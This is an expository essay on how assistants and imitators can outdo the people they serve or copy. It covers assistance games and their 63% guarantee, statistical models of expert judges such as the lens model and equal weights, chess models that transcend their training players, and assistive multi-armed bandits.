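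It helps to picture the person's actions as buttons. The assistant's policy attaches one response to each button. A menu *M* is a set of buttons together with their responses, and the value-of-assistance function gives the reward that the menu makes possible:

$$f_\theta(M) = \max_{(h,a)\in M} r(h,a;\theta)$$

Here *h* is a button, *a* is the response attached to it and *r* is the reward. An empty menu has the value 0. The formula takes the maximum because the person knows what they want and what each button does, so they press the best one, which is called a *best response*. Despite its name, the function gives the whole reward with assistance, without subtracting what the person would have achieved alone.

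A larger menu is never worse, because a best responder can ignore the additions. Additions also bring diminishing returns, a property called *submodularity*. An outcome worth 7 adds 7 to the value of an empty menu, 4 to that of a menu whose best outcome is worth 3, and 2 to that of a menu whose best outcome is worth 5. Both properties still hold when the value is averaged over different preferences.

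Submodularity is useful because there are too many joint policies to check. Even 8 possible preferences, 4 buttons and 10 responses already give about 655 million. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' learning algorithms avoid this search. Over time, the algorithms' average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned.

The easiest case for seeing where 63% comes from is one in which buttons affect nothing except what the assistant learns. The assistant can then add responses one at a time, each time choosing the one that raises the average reward most. With *k* buttons, the best *k* responses together would close the whole gap between the current menu and the optimum. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of them must close 1/*k* of the gap by itself. After *k* additions, the fraction of the gap that remains is at most

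$$\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^k < \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.37$$

When the buttons also affect the reward directly, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues reach the same factor by solving a smoothed version of the problem and rounding the answer.

An assistant that adds one response at a time can miss the best combination. For example, a person ordering lunch has six equally likely moods and two buttons, and the assistant assigns one of three lunch boxes to each button. The first box suits moods 1 to 3, the second suits moods 4 to 6, and the third suits moods 2 to 5. The assistant picks the third box first because it suits the most moods, but adding either of the others then covers only five of the six moods. The first and second boxes together would have covered all six.

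Trying every pair works with three boxes, but soon becomes impossible as the numbers grow. This is the *maximum coverage* problem, and Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best coverage is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show how to turn any coverage problem into an assistance game, with moods as preferences and boxes as responses. A fast assistant that guaranteed, say, 70% would therefore also solve a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution. This result concerns the worst case, and an assistant may do much better in ordinary cases.

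The guarantee requires the person to work out what every combination of button and response would have been worth in earlier rounds, plan both players' policies, and then follow their own. They also have to change plans rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. If the two agree on a code beforehand, the person can spell out each new plan in a series of button presses, and the shortfall from the 63% benchmark grows more slowly. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the shortfall after 10,000 rounds is 100 with a code and 1,000 without one.

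### When the person responds by a flawed score

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues do not consider a person who misjudges the outcomes. What follows is a derivation from their definition and not a result in their paper. It keeps the menu and changes one assumption: the person presses the button whose outcome has the highest *score*. The value of a menu is then the true value of whatever the person picks:

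$$g(M) = V\left(\arg\max_{x\in M} S(x)\right)$$

Take three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | True value V | Score S |
|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 4 |
| Y | 2 | 6 |
| Z | 6 | 7 |

At first, the assistant makes only X available, and the person picks it for a value of 5. The assistant then attaches Y to a second button. The person prefers Y and picks it, so the value falls to 2. A best responder would still have picked X. Adding an option can therefore lower the value when the person is not a best responder.

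Diminishing returns can also fail. Adding Z to a menu of only X raises the value from 5 to 6, a gain of 1, while adding Z to the larger menu of X and Y raises the value from 2 to 6, a gain of 4.

The argument for 63% relied on both properties, so the guarantee does not carry over to this person. No smaller percentage is guaranteed either if the assistant still assumes a best response. Y's true value could be 0.01, and the assistant would still calculate that adding Y does no harm. The hardness result does carry over, because a person with an accurate score is a special case of a person with any score.

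Noise alone can also make an extra option harmful, but usually less so. If the person scores X and Y correctly at 5 and 2 and chooses by softmax with β = 1, adding Y reduces the average value from 5 to 4.86. With the flawed scores of 4 and 6, the same β gives an average of 2.36, which falls towards 2 as β increases.

If every score is within ε of the true value, the person can prefer a worse outcome to a better one only when the outcomes' true values differ by at most 2ε. With errors of up to half a point, the person can therefore lose at most one point of value per choice.

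An assistant could also protect the person by leaving Y off the menu, as Masarwy and colleagues' helper does when it withholds a reading that would mislead the actor. To do that, the assistant needs to predict that the person will choose Y, which it can learn from past choices. It also needs to know that Y is worth less than X, but the person's choices suggest the opposite.

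## Statistical models of expert judges

Psychologists were building statistical models of experts' scoring, and testing them against the experts, long before machine learning became common. They call the method *judgmental bootstrapping*, which is unrelated to the resampling technique that statisticians call the bootstrap. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) describes it as turning an expert's rules into a quantitative model by regressing the expert's forecasts on the information the expert used. In many of these studies, the researchers also knew how the cases had turned out, so they could measure how much accuracy the model gained over the expert by being consistent and how much of the expert's error it kept.

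### From ratings to a formula

Suppose an admissions officer rates 200 applicants from their test scores, grades and references, which are called *cues*. A researcher uses linear regression to find the weighted sum of the cues that best reproduces the officer's ratings, then uses this formula to rate new applicants in the officer's place. The researcher does not use the first 200 applicants' later outcomes to choose the weights. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, distinguishes such a model from an *actuarial* one, in which the researcher fits the weights to the outcomes.

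In 1923, before the idea had its name, Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, proposed using linear models to analyse "what is on the corn judge's mind". The formula only needs to give ratings similar to the judges', whether or not they compute a weighted sum in their heads.

It will leave out two things. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, points out that a clinician "has his days": boredom, fatigue and distraction lead the same person to rate the same case differently. A fixed formula has no such lapses. But a weighted sum also misses any valid reasoning that doesn't fit its form, such as treating a high score on one test as alarming only when another score is low. The *lens model equation* shows how the two balance:

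$$r = G\,R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

All the terms are correlations:

- *r* is the correlation between the expert's ratings and the outcome. Psychologists call it the expert's validity.
- *Rₑ* is the correlation between the outcome and the weighted sum of cues that best predicts it.
- *Rₛ* is the correlation between the expert's ratings and the weighted sum that best reproduces them.
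- *G* is the correlation between those two weighted sums. It equals 1 if the expert weights the cues in the right proportions.
- *C* is the correlation between the part of the ratings and the part of the outcome that the two weighted sums leave unexplained. It is positive if the expert notices something valid that a weighted sum misses.

The equation comes from splitting the expert's rating and the outcome each into a weighted sum of the cues and a remainder. In a regression, the remainder is uncorrelated with every cue, so neither remainder correlates with either weighted sum. The first term therefore comes from the correlation between the two weighted sums, and the second from the correlation between the two remainders. If the expert's weighted sum replaces the expert's rating, the expert's remainder disappears and *Rₛ* becomes 1, so the validity of the expert's model is *G·Rₑ*.

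If *Rₑ* = 0.7, *Rₛ* = 0.8, *G* = 0.8 and *C* = 0, the expert's validity is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.448, and the model's is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The best weighted sum for predicting the outcome would reach 0.70. The model improves on the expert by applying the expert's weights consistently, but those weights are wrong, which accounts for the remaining gap of 0.14.

If we assume that ratings and outcomes follow a normal distribution, we can convert these correlations into true value. An employer who always hires the highest-rated of ten applicants then gets someone who is, on average, 1.54 × *r* standard deviations better than the typical applicant, where *r* is the correlation. This gain is 0.69 with the expert's ratings, 0.86 with the model's and 1.08 with the best weights. The value of assistance is therefore 0.17 standard deviations, and the employer still loses 0.22 because the model's weights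 are not the best ones.

If *C* is 0.3 instead, the second term adds about 0.129, so the expert reaches about 0.577 and beats the model, which stays at 0.56. They break even when *C* is about 0.26. The model is an imperfect copy of the expert because it discards the expert's valid reasoning about combinations of cues along with the lapses. A more flexible model might keep some of that reasoning. This is consistent with the earlier result that a perfect copy removes only lapses and incomplete search.

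In general, the model beats the expert when

$$G R_e(1-R_s) > C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

If *G* is negative, the condition fails unless *C* is negative too. With *G* at −0.5 and the other values as in the first example, the model's validity is −0.35, lower than the expert's −0.28, because the model applies the expert's wrong idea more consistently.

### Clinicians, an admissions committee and loan officers

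Goldberg used 29 clinical psychologists' ratings of 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. All the patients had been clearly diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis. The psychologists saw only each patient's 11 scores from a questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, and rated the patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to each psychologist's ratings.

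The models agreed with the actual diagnoses better than the clinicians did in 25 of 29 comparisons. This advantage held up on patients who had not been used to fit the models. When the models were fitted to half the patients and tested on the other half, they still did better than the clinicians in 86% of comparisons. When they were fitted to only a tenth of the patients, they did better in 72%.

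The gains were small, however. On average, the clinicians' validity was 0.28 and their models' was 0.31, while the best weighted sum reached 0.46. The models closed about a sixth of the gap between the clinicians and that formula, and the rest was due to wrong weights. The average of all 29 clinicians' ratings had a validity of 0.35, higher than the typical model's. A clinician's consistency, *Rₛ*, was unrelated to their accuracy.

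In one group of 181 patients, the typical clinician's validity was 0.20 and the typical model's was only 0.13. *G* was just 0.24, so the weighted sums had little validity to gain from consistency. *C* was 0.19, and about half of the clinicians' validity came from the second term of the equation, which covers what the weighted sums did not capture.

Goldberg also quotes a 1965 warning from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that such a model will copy any misconception the judges share.

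In 1971, Robyn Dawes published a study of graduate admissions in psychology at the University of Oregon, which he describes again in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979). In spring 1969, faculty members rated 111 students who had entered the programme between 1964 and 1967, from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). The admissions committee's original ratings correlated 0.19 with these later ratings, and a model of the committee reached 0.25. A regression that predicted the later ratings directly, using only a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's previous college, reached 0.38 on new students.

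The committee's figure of 0.19 is very uncertain. Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students for that comparison because the committee had changed its rating scale slightly from year to year. The 95% interval therefore runs from roughly −0.24 to 0.56. The study fits the general pattern but could hardly establish it alone.

The one published exception that Dawes knew of in 1979 came from banking. Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict from five financial ratios which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right about 74% of the firms and their models about 72%, and 77% of the officers beat their own models. Goldberg then noticed that many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, which suit a weighted sum badly. After he rescaled the ratios, 72% of the models beat the officers they were based on, so much of the officers' apparent advantage had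 come from the form of the model. A single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80% of the firms correctly, more than the average officer or model.

### How large the gain usually is

*General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (Camerer, 1981) compares the conditions under which bootstrapping should work with data from many studies. Camerer concluded that it improves judgements slightly under almost any realistic conditions, and argued that people could therefore apply it "blindly" where nobody has good data on outcomes.

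*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) later pooled 259 tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 individual judgements. The published version (2008) covers 249 tasks from 86 papers, so its averages may differ. In the 2007 data, average validity was 0.55 for people, 0.64 for the models of them and 0.79 for the best weighted sums. Consistency thus recovered 0.09 of the 0.24 gap between people and the best weighted sums, or a little over a third.

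The averages also suggest why Camerer could be so confident. With the average *G*, *Rₑ* and *Rₛ* in the equation, *C* would have to be about 0.35 for the person to match the model, but the average *C* was 0.05. This comparison may overstate the models' advantage, because the papers gave no value for *C* in many laboratory experiments, and Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero. They also calculated the models' validity as *G·Rₑ* from the original data, and note that a proper test needs new cases.

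The method helps less when the judges are experts. Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts had an average *C* of 0.17, against 0.03 for novices. The difference may reflect skill with combinations of cues, or information that the researchers didn't measure. Experts were no more accurate than novices overall, even allowing for differences in *C* and in how predictable the tasks were. The models also had a smaller advantage where judges had to find or assess the cues themselves, as when a radiologist must decide whether a shadow is present before a regression can use it.

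Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, excluded experiments in which people received feedback or could learn as they went, because professionals seldom get such feedback. The models outperformed the judges in 42 of the remaining 52 tasks. Their average advantage was 0.07, with 0.03 over experts and 0.12 over novices. The uncertainty ranges for the two groups overlap, and Kaufmann and Wittmann see no clear evidence of a difference between them. The figure for experts is also compatible with no gain.

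There is some evidence from working organisations as well. Armstrong reports three studies in which bootstrapping improved companies' production decisions.

Camerer's advice to apply the method blindly is therefore a reasonable bet on a small average gain. But the advice is hard to check when people have no outcome data, which is when they would most want the method. They can still estimate *Rₛ*, which measures how well the formula reproduces the expert, but not *G*, which measures how good the expert's weights are.

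### Why equal weights can beat the expert's weights

If consistency is what helps, an obvious further test is to see whether the expert's weights matter much at all. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tried this by choosing weights at random. They kept only the direction of each cue, so that better grades always counted in an applicant's favour, and put the cues on a common scale. They drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each task. They also tried giving every cue the same weight. Dawes reports the following average validities:

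| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
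| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of ellipses in an experiment | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

The judges' models clearly beat random weights only in the ellipse task, where the experimenters had calculated each ellipse's value from its size, shape and greyness, and the participants saw the right answer after every guess. In two of the other tasks, random weights did considerably better. This suggests that the judges' weights usually carried little information beyond the directions of the cues.

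Equal weights did better than the judges' models in all five. One reason is that quite different weights often produce similar rankings. If two cues are uncorrelated and equally variable, the sum that counts the first cue twice has a correlation of 0.80 with the sum that counts the second cue twice. The agreement is higher still when the cues are positively correlated, as grades and test scores usually are. Dawes calls this a flat maximum, because moving some way from the best weights reduces accuracy only slightly.

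Equal weights usually lie in the middle of the plausible range, so they are seldom very far from the best ones. Suppose the best weights for two uncorrelated cues are 3 and 2, but an expert uses 1 and 3. The expert's *G* is then 0.79, about the same as in the earlier example. Equal weights, which use only the expert's knowledge that both cues matter, give a *G* of 0.98. If *Rₑ* is 0.7, the expert's model has a validity of about 0.55 and the equally weighted sum about 0.69.

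Equal weights also predict better than random weights do on average. Adding up many randomly weighted sums gives a total very close to an equally weighted sum, because the random differences in the weights cancel out. If each sum has some validity, the total is more valid than the individual sums are on average.

An expert's weights can still be better than equal ones. If only the first of two uncorrelated cues matters, an expert who uses weights of 3 and 1 has a *G* of 0.95, while equal weights give 0.71. Even with equal weights, someone has to choose the cues and know whether each one should raise or lower the score. In Dawes's view, experts are good at this but much worse at combining the cues.

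Equal weighting is therefore consistent with the limit on copying a person's scores, because it does better by copying less of them. Like the straight-line restriction in the earlier student-teacher example, the assumption that several relevant cues deserve similar weights does not come from the judges' ratings.

The approach can also help where nobody agrees on the weights. In the 1970s the Denver police wanted to change their ammunition, and opponents objected that the proposed bullet would cause worse injuries. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers which qualities mattered, and asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on those qualities. Because the policymakers could not settle on weights, Hammond and Adelman weighted the qualities equally. They found a bullet that was more likely to stop an attacker and less likely to cause serious injury than the standard one,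 and the city council accepted it. No later event could have shown which weights were right. However, all except eight of the bullets were worse than some other bullet on both stopping power and risk of harm, so any sensible weights would have led to one of those eight.

### Learning from outcomes

Outcome data can show that experts noticed the right things but combined them badly. Hillel Einhorn studied three pathologists who examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. The pathologists rated nine features of each biopsy and then gave an overall rating of severity. Dawes reports that the overall ratings had virtually no correlation with how long the patients lived. Models of those ratings predicted survival no better, and Kaufmann and Wittmann give the models' advantage as −0.01. But a regression fitted to survival times did predict survival from the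 pathologists' ratings of the features.

Dawes suggests that a regression fitted to outcomes may need 15 or 20 cases for each cue before its weights predict new cases better than equal weights do. In three rows of the table, equal weights did better than the regression.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, uses far more data, covering about 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to base this decision on the risk that the defendant would fail to appear in court. The researchers trained a model to predict failure to appear from the defendant's age, current charges and criminal record. Judges had released 48.5% of the 1% of defendants the model rated riskiest, and 56.3%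 of those released failed to appear. The researchers estimate that following the model could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduce the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more failures to appear.

They also tested a model that predicted whether a judge would release each defendant. Releasing the defendants this model rated most likely to be released gave better results than the judges' actual decisions, so bootstrapping also worked with a model much more flexible than a weighted sum. Judges see things that are missing from the records, such as how a defendant behaves in court. If that information had improved their decisions on balance, replacing the judges with a model that lacked it should have made the results worse. The researchers conclude that whatever led judges away from their usual pattern added more noise than useful information.

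Training on outcomes has its own problem, because a court learns whether defendants will appear only if a judge releases them. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. Fifty have family in the courtroom, and 10% of these would miss their court date. The other 50 have nobody there, and 60% would miss it. A judge who notices the difference releases only the first 50. The failure rate in the court's data is then 10%, so a model trained on that data recommends releasing all 100, and 35 fail to appear. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. The hiring data that Li and colleagues studied had the same gap, as did Dawes's Oregon study, where faculty could rate only admitted students.

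Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues got around part of the problem by comparing lenient and stricter judges, to whom the courts assign cases more or less at random. In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 18 fail to appear in court. A stricter judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, of whom 14 fail to appear. The researchers can use the model to choose ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. If eight of those ten missed court, ten failures remain among the other 80, compared with the stricter judge's 14. Every outcome in this comparison is known because it includes only defendants whom a judge released. In the real data, the model also did better than the stricter judges.

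The comparison can show which released defendants a judge should have jailed, but not how defendants whom even lenient judges jail would have behaved if released. The estimates of 24.7% and 41.9% involve releasing some defendants whom the judges had jailed, so they depend partly on assuming that these defendants resemble released defendants with similar records.

A model trained on failures to appear may also fail to account for other things judges care about, such as violent crime. If judges were releasing some defendants likely to miss court so they could jail more dangerous ones, part of the apparent improvement would disappear. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues checked for this and found the model's choices could reduce every category of crime they measured, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities in jailing.

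## Chess and language models trained on many imperfect people

The psychologists' formulas usually copied one judge at a time, but developers train language models on the writing of a great many people. If those people overrate different options, their mistakes can cancel out, as they partly did when Goldberg averaged his clinicians' ratings.

Imitators are not generally intended to outperform the experts they copy, according to the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025). In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied when imitators do so anyway. They use "transcendence" for a model that does better on average than each of the people it learned from.

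### Three chess models

Zhang and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the next character in written records of games from Lichess, a free chess website. The networks never saw a board, and nobody gave them the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers trained each model only on games by players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. The average player is rated around 1500. They then rated the models by having each play 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three strengths. A model lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

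A setting called *temperature*, τ, controls how a model's predictions become moves. At τ = 1, the model plays each move with its predicted probability. Near zero, it almost always plays the most probable move. The researchers tried temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5. At 0.001, the model capped at 1000 reached a rating of about 1450 to 1500, and the model capped at 1300 reached about 1500. Both models exceeded their caps only at low temperatures. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap.

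The researchers also used Stockfish to evaluate individual moves by the model capped at 1000:

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Moves matching Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% |

An average gain of about two percentage points is consistent with a rating gain of 450 points or more because the improvement came mostly from a small number of positions, where it could exceed five percentage points. Weak players often play reasonably until one serious blunder, so avoiding a few blunders can change many results.

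### Why a low temperature works like a vote

If *P*(*a*) is the model's predicted probability of move *a*, the usual temperature formula is

$$P_\tau(a) = \frac{P(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b P(b)^{1/\tau}}$$

This is the softmax rule again, with the logarithm of the probability as the score and 1/τ as β. Suppose that in some position 40% of players would choose move A, 35% B and 25% C. A model that has learned these shares plays A 40% of the time at τ = 1, 46% at τ = 0.5 and 79% at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.001 it practically always plays A, the most popular move. Zhang and Malach (2024), in *Transcendence*, a blog post about the same research, compare this to a beginner who stands in front of an auditorium full of 1000-rated players and always plays the move that most of them shout.

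Without the lower temperature, a model that imitates a mix of players does no better than the best of them. If three players' moves are worth 5, 6 and 7 on average, the model's moves average 6. Zhang and colleagues prove this limit for any number of players, assuming that each is equally likely to have supplied any given training example.

Voting can also remove errors that greater consistency would not. Suppose one player finds the best move 40% of the time and plays a bad move, X, the other 60%. A second player finds the best move equally often but otherwise plays a different bad move, Y. At a low temperature, a copy of the first player always plays X and a copy of the second always plays Y, so each copy has a scoring loss. A copy of both players predicts the best move at 40% and X and Y at 30% each, so at a low temperature it always plays the best move.

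### When players make the same mistake

Suppose three players each choose between a right move and a wrong one, and each chooses correctly 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such players, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. If the players always make the same errors, the majority is right 60% of the time, however many vote.

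Real errors probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose each player finds the right move 70% of the time in three quarters of positions, but only 30% of the time in the remaining quarter, where there is a tempting mistake. Each player is still right 60% of the time overall. A very large crowd's vote would be right in nearly all of the easier positions, but in the tempting ones voting would reduce accuracy from 30% to almost 0%, so the crowd's overall accuracy would level off near 75%. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that the same happens with repeated answers from one language model. If a particular wrong answer is more probable than the right one, the chance that a majority vote gives the right answer falls to zero as the number of samples grows.

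Zhang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the model that did not exceed its cap. A 1000-rated player may play like a 1500-rated player who makes extra random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player may not play like a 2000-rated player who makes extra random mistakes. In support, they found that players' choices in the same position varied less in the data capped at 1500 than in the data with lower caps, though they could measure this only in positions that occurred often, mostly openings and endgames. The measure also does not show whether players vary less because they make fewer slips, because they share more mistakes, or both. Alternatively, since all three models ended up near 1500, that might be the limit for networks of this size playing without seeing the board.

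Shared errors also limit voting among language models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice legal questions. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The paper attributes this to correlated errors, though giving weaker models an equal vote probably contributed. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but this is weak evidence of what the models collectively know, because 15 random guessers would include a right answer about 99% of the time if each question had four options.

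### Cunningham's five mechanisms

Voting is only one way in which an imitator can do better than its sources. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, an essay by an economist, describes five:

- *Noise.* People's answers vary, and a model that consistently gives the average answer has a smaller error than people have on average.
- *Specialisation.* People mostly write about what they know, so a model answers questions about fish as a fish specialist would. It also answers questions about astrology as an astrologer would.
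- *Interpolation.* A model can combine what different people know. One person knows that soup, bread and coffee cost 8 together and that the soup costs 2. Another knows the same total and that the bread costs 1. Neither can work out the price of the coffee, but a model that learns from both can: it costs 5.
- *Priors.* A model may assume a better pattern than people do. If astronomical records contain a cycle that nobody has noticed, a model trained to predict the records might continue it correctly.
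- *Tacit knowledge.* People can often recognise a good answer without being able to produce one or explain how they recognised it, and a model of their judgements can be used to search for better answers.

Cunningham also distinguishes four grades of "superhuman" performance. As an example, suppose two people answer two questions, and the right answer to both is 10. The first person says 10 and 14, and the second says 16 and 8. The last column gives the average squared error that a model must match or beat to reach each grade.

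| Grade | Standard | Error to match or beat |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | The average of the individual people's errors | 14 |
| Medium | The error of the people's average answer | 5 |
| Strong | The error of the best single person | 8 |
| Super-strong | The error of whoever is best on each question | 2 |

A model that gives the average answers, 13 and 11, has an error of 5 and meets every grade except super-strong. Medium is harder to reach than strong in this example, but it can be easier with other numbers. The two better chess models exceeded the strong standard, if the standard is applied to playing strength instead of squared error. According to Cunningham, a model can reach the first three grades by reducing noise and combining specialists, but it needs interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge to reach super-strong.

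Only the same three mechanisms can correct an error everyone shares, because they use more than the answers people give. If every person in the data gives the same wrong answer, the average is that answer and no specialist has a better one. Specialisation does help when most people are wrong but the few who know the subject write about it most. Interpolation can find the right answer if people have recorded the facts that imply it. Better priors, meaning good assumptions built into the model, can find it if people's observations are accurate but their theory is wrong. Tacit knowledge can help if people would recognise the right answer when they saw it.

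The wording of the request can also matter. Cunningham suggests that a model asked where Venus will be on a certain date would give the answer people would give, including their mistakes. If asked to complete a record of where an observer *saw* Venus, it might use the more accurate pattern. This example is hypothetical, and in 2023 Cunningham knew of no clear case in which a language model had beaten people because of better priors. Chatbots are also imperfect evidence about imitation alone, because developers train them on people's ratings too.

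Cunningham's formal model includes the earlier limit as a special case. If one person records everything they have observed, and the computer starts with the same assumptions, it will answer every question exactly as that person would. If two people have observed different things and write down only what they observed, the computer does at least as well as either. Cunningham conjectures that if they also write down guesses about everything else, the computer will learn roughly the average of their beliefs and do worse than each person on the questions that person knew about.

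### Simulated specialists

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested three of these routes on facts about fictional people and places. They wrote texts from the perspective of simulated experts, who each held some true and some false beliefs, then trained language models on the texts.

In the first test, the experts' errors were independent. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. The right answer could be the most common one with only about 20 experts giving it, because the other 80 were scattered over many wrong answers. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of the individual experts.

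The second test was about specialisation. Suppose 90 people out of 100 share a misconception and the other ten know the right answer. If everyone writes about the subject equally often, the misconception appears more often. If each of the ten writes about it 20 times as often as each of the others, the right answer outnumbers the misconception by 200 to 90. Abreu and colleagues varied how closely experts kept to subjects they knew, and accuracy rose with specialisation. With enough experts, it was nearly perfect even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

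Specialisation can let a model outperform the people it imitates, even without a lower temperature. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's. On an even mix of questions, both score 60%. If each writes 80% of the training answers in their own field, a model that simply imitates those answers scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. For two experts, Abreu and colleagues prove that such a model can beat both only if, on balance, the better expert on a question is also more likely to have answered it. On subjects where the least accurate people write the most, imitation would make the answers worse.

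The third test required the model to combine two facts that no single expert knew together, such as where someone was born and the capital of that country. The model got 34% of these questions right, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which words tend to occur together. Accuracy rose above 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate step. Writing out the step turns the problem back into specialisation, because each step is a fact that at least one expert knows. So the evidence for combining knowledge is weaker than the evidence for voting or specialisation, and all of it comes from artificial data. Abreu and colleagues add that their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

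### Estimating who is good at what

Instead of relying on specialists to write more, a developer can try to work out who they are. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, do this using only records of what each person did in each situation. They assume that person *i* follows the best policy with probability ρᵢ and otherwise picks at random among *n* actions:

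$$P_i(a) = \rho_i\,P^*(a) + \frac{1-\rho_i}{n}$$

Here *P\** is the best policy, and ρᵢ can depend on the situation. The method searches for the policy and expertise levels that together make the recorded actions most likely.

In one example, the best policy picks three actions 10%, 10% and 80% of the time. One person follows it exactly, while a less skilled person picks the actions 30%, 30% and 40% of the time. Ordinary imitation learns the average of the two, which is 20%, 20% and 60%. The new method can recover the best policy by using both people's behaviour in other situations to work out who is more skilled in this one.

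In a simulation with three tasks, each of three demonstrators was skilled at one task and acted almost at random in the other two. The best demonstrator averaged a reward of 0.44, ordinary imitation 0.10 and the new method 0.70. When the demonstrators acted well half the time outside their own task, the new method averaged 0.86, slightly less than the best demonstrator's 0.90. The researchers also tested the method on real chess endgames, where its estimates of five player groups' expertise rose with the groups' actual ratings. Both the new method's policy and ordinary imitation played badly, but the new method's policy lost an average of 3.27 pawns' worth of advantage per move, compared with 4.00 for imitation.

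The formula also shows how large a majority one expert can outweigh. Suppose there are ten possible moves, and other positions have shown that one player has ρ = 0.95 and several others have ρ = 0.3. The strong player's choice multiplies the odds that a move is the best one, relative to a move that player did not choose, by 191. Each weak player's choice multiplies them by only about 5.3. If three weak players agree on a different move, their combined factor is about 148, so the strong player's move is still more likely to be best. If four agree, the factor is about 780, and their move is more likely to be best.

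Like Beliaev and colleagues' model, this calculation treats the weak players' errors as independent. If all four learned the same bad move from the same book, their agreement is worth much less than 780, but the method cannot adjust for this. If nearly everyone shares the same mistakes across many positions, the method will tend to treat those mistakes as the best policy and give low expertise to the few players who avoid them.

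## Assisting a person who is still learning what they like

So far, the people whose choices a system copies have mostly had settled scores. But someone new to a music service doesn't yet know how much they will enjoy each genre. Their score for jazz is a guess based on the few jazz songs they have heard, and it can change with each new one. An assistant that chooses what they hear can therefore change their score.

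Chan and colleagues study this situation with the *assistive multi-armed bandit*. In a standard multi-armed bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines, or "arms", without knowing how well each one pays. In the assistive version, the person requests an arm in each round, and a robot sees the request but can pull a different arm. The person then sees which arm the robot pulled and what reward it gave, but the robot never sees the reward. *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, a co-author's retrospective, calls this setup probably the simplest assistance game in which the person is learning about their own rewards.

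In the music version, the person asks for a genre, the robot plays a song from that genre or another, and the person enjoys it (reward 1) or doesn't (reward 0). The true value of a genre is the share of its songs the person enjoys. If that share is 70% for jazz and 50% for folk, playing a folk song instead of a jazz song loses 0.2 reward on average.

### Copying someone who already knows

The easiest person to help knows their own tastes but is inconsistent. Suppose they request jazz 60% of the time and folk 40%, independently each time. Unaided, they lose 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 per song, or 80 over 1,000 songs. A robot can simply play whichever genre the person has requested most often so far. Chan and colleagues' Proposition 1 limits this robot's total expected regret, however long it plays:

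$$\text{regret} \le \sum_{i} \frac{\mu^* - \mu_i}{\left(\sqrt{f^*} - \sqrt{f_i}\right)^2}$$

Here μ\* is the best option's true value and *f*\* is its share of requests. μᵢ and *fᵢ* are the same quantities for option *i*, and the sum runs over every option except the best. For jazz and folk, the limit is 0.2 / (√0.6 − √0.4)² ≈ 9.9.

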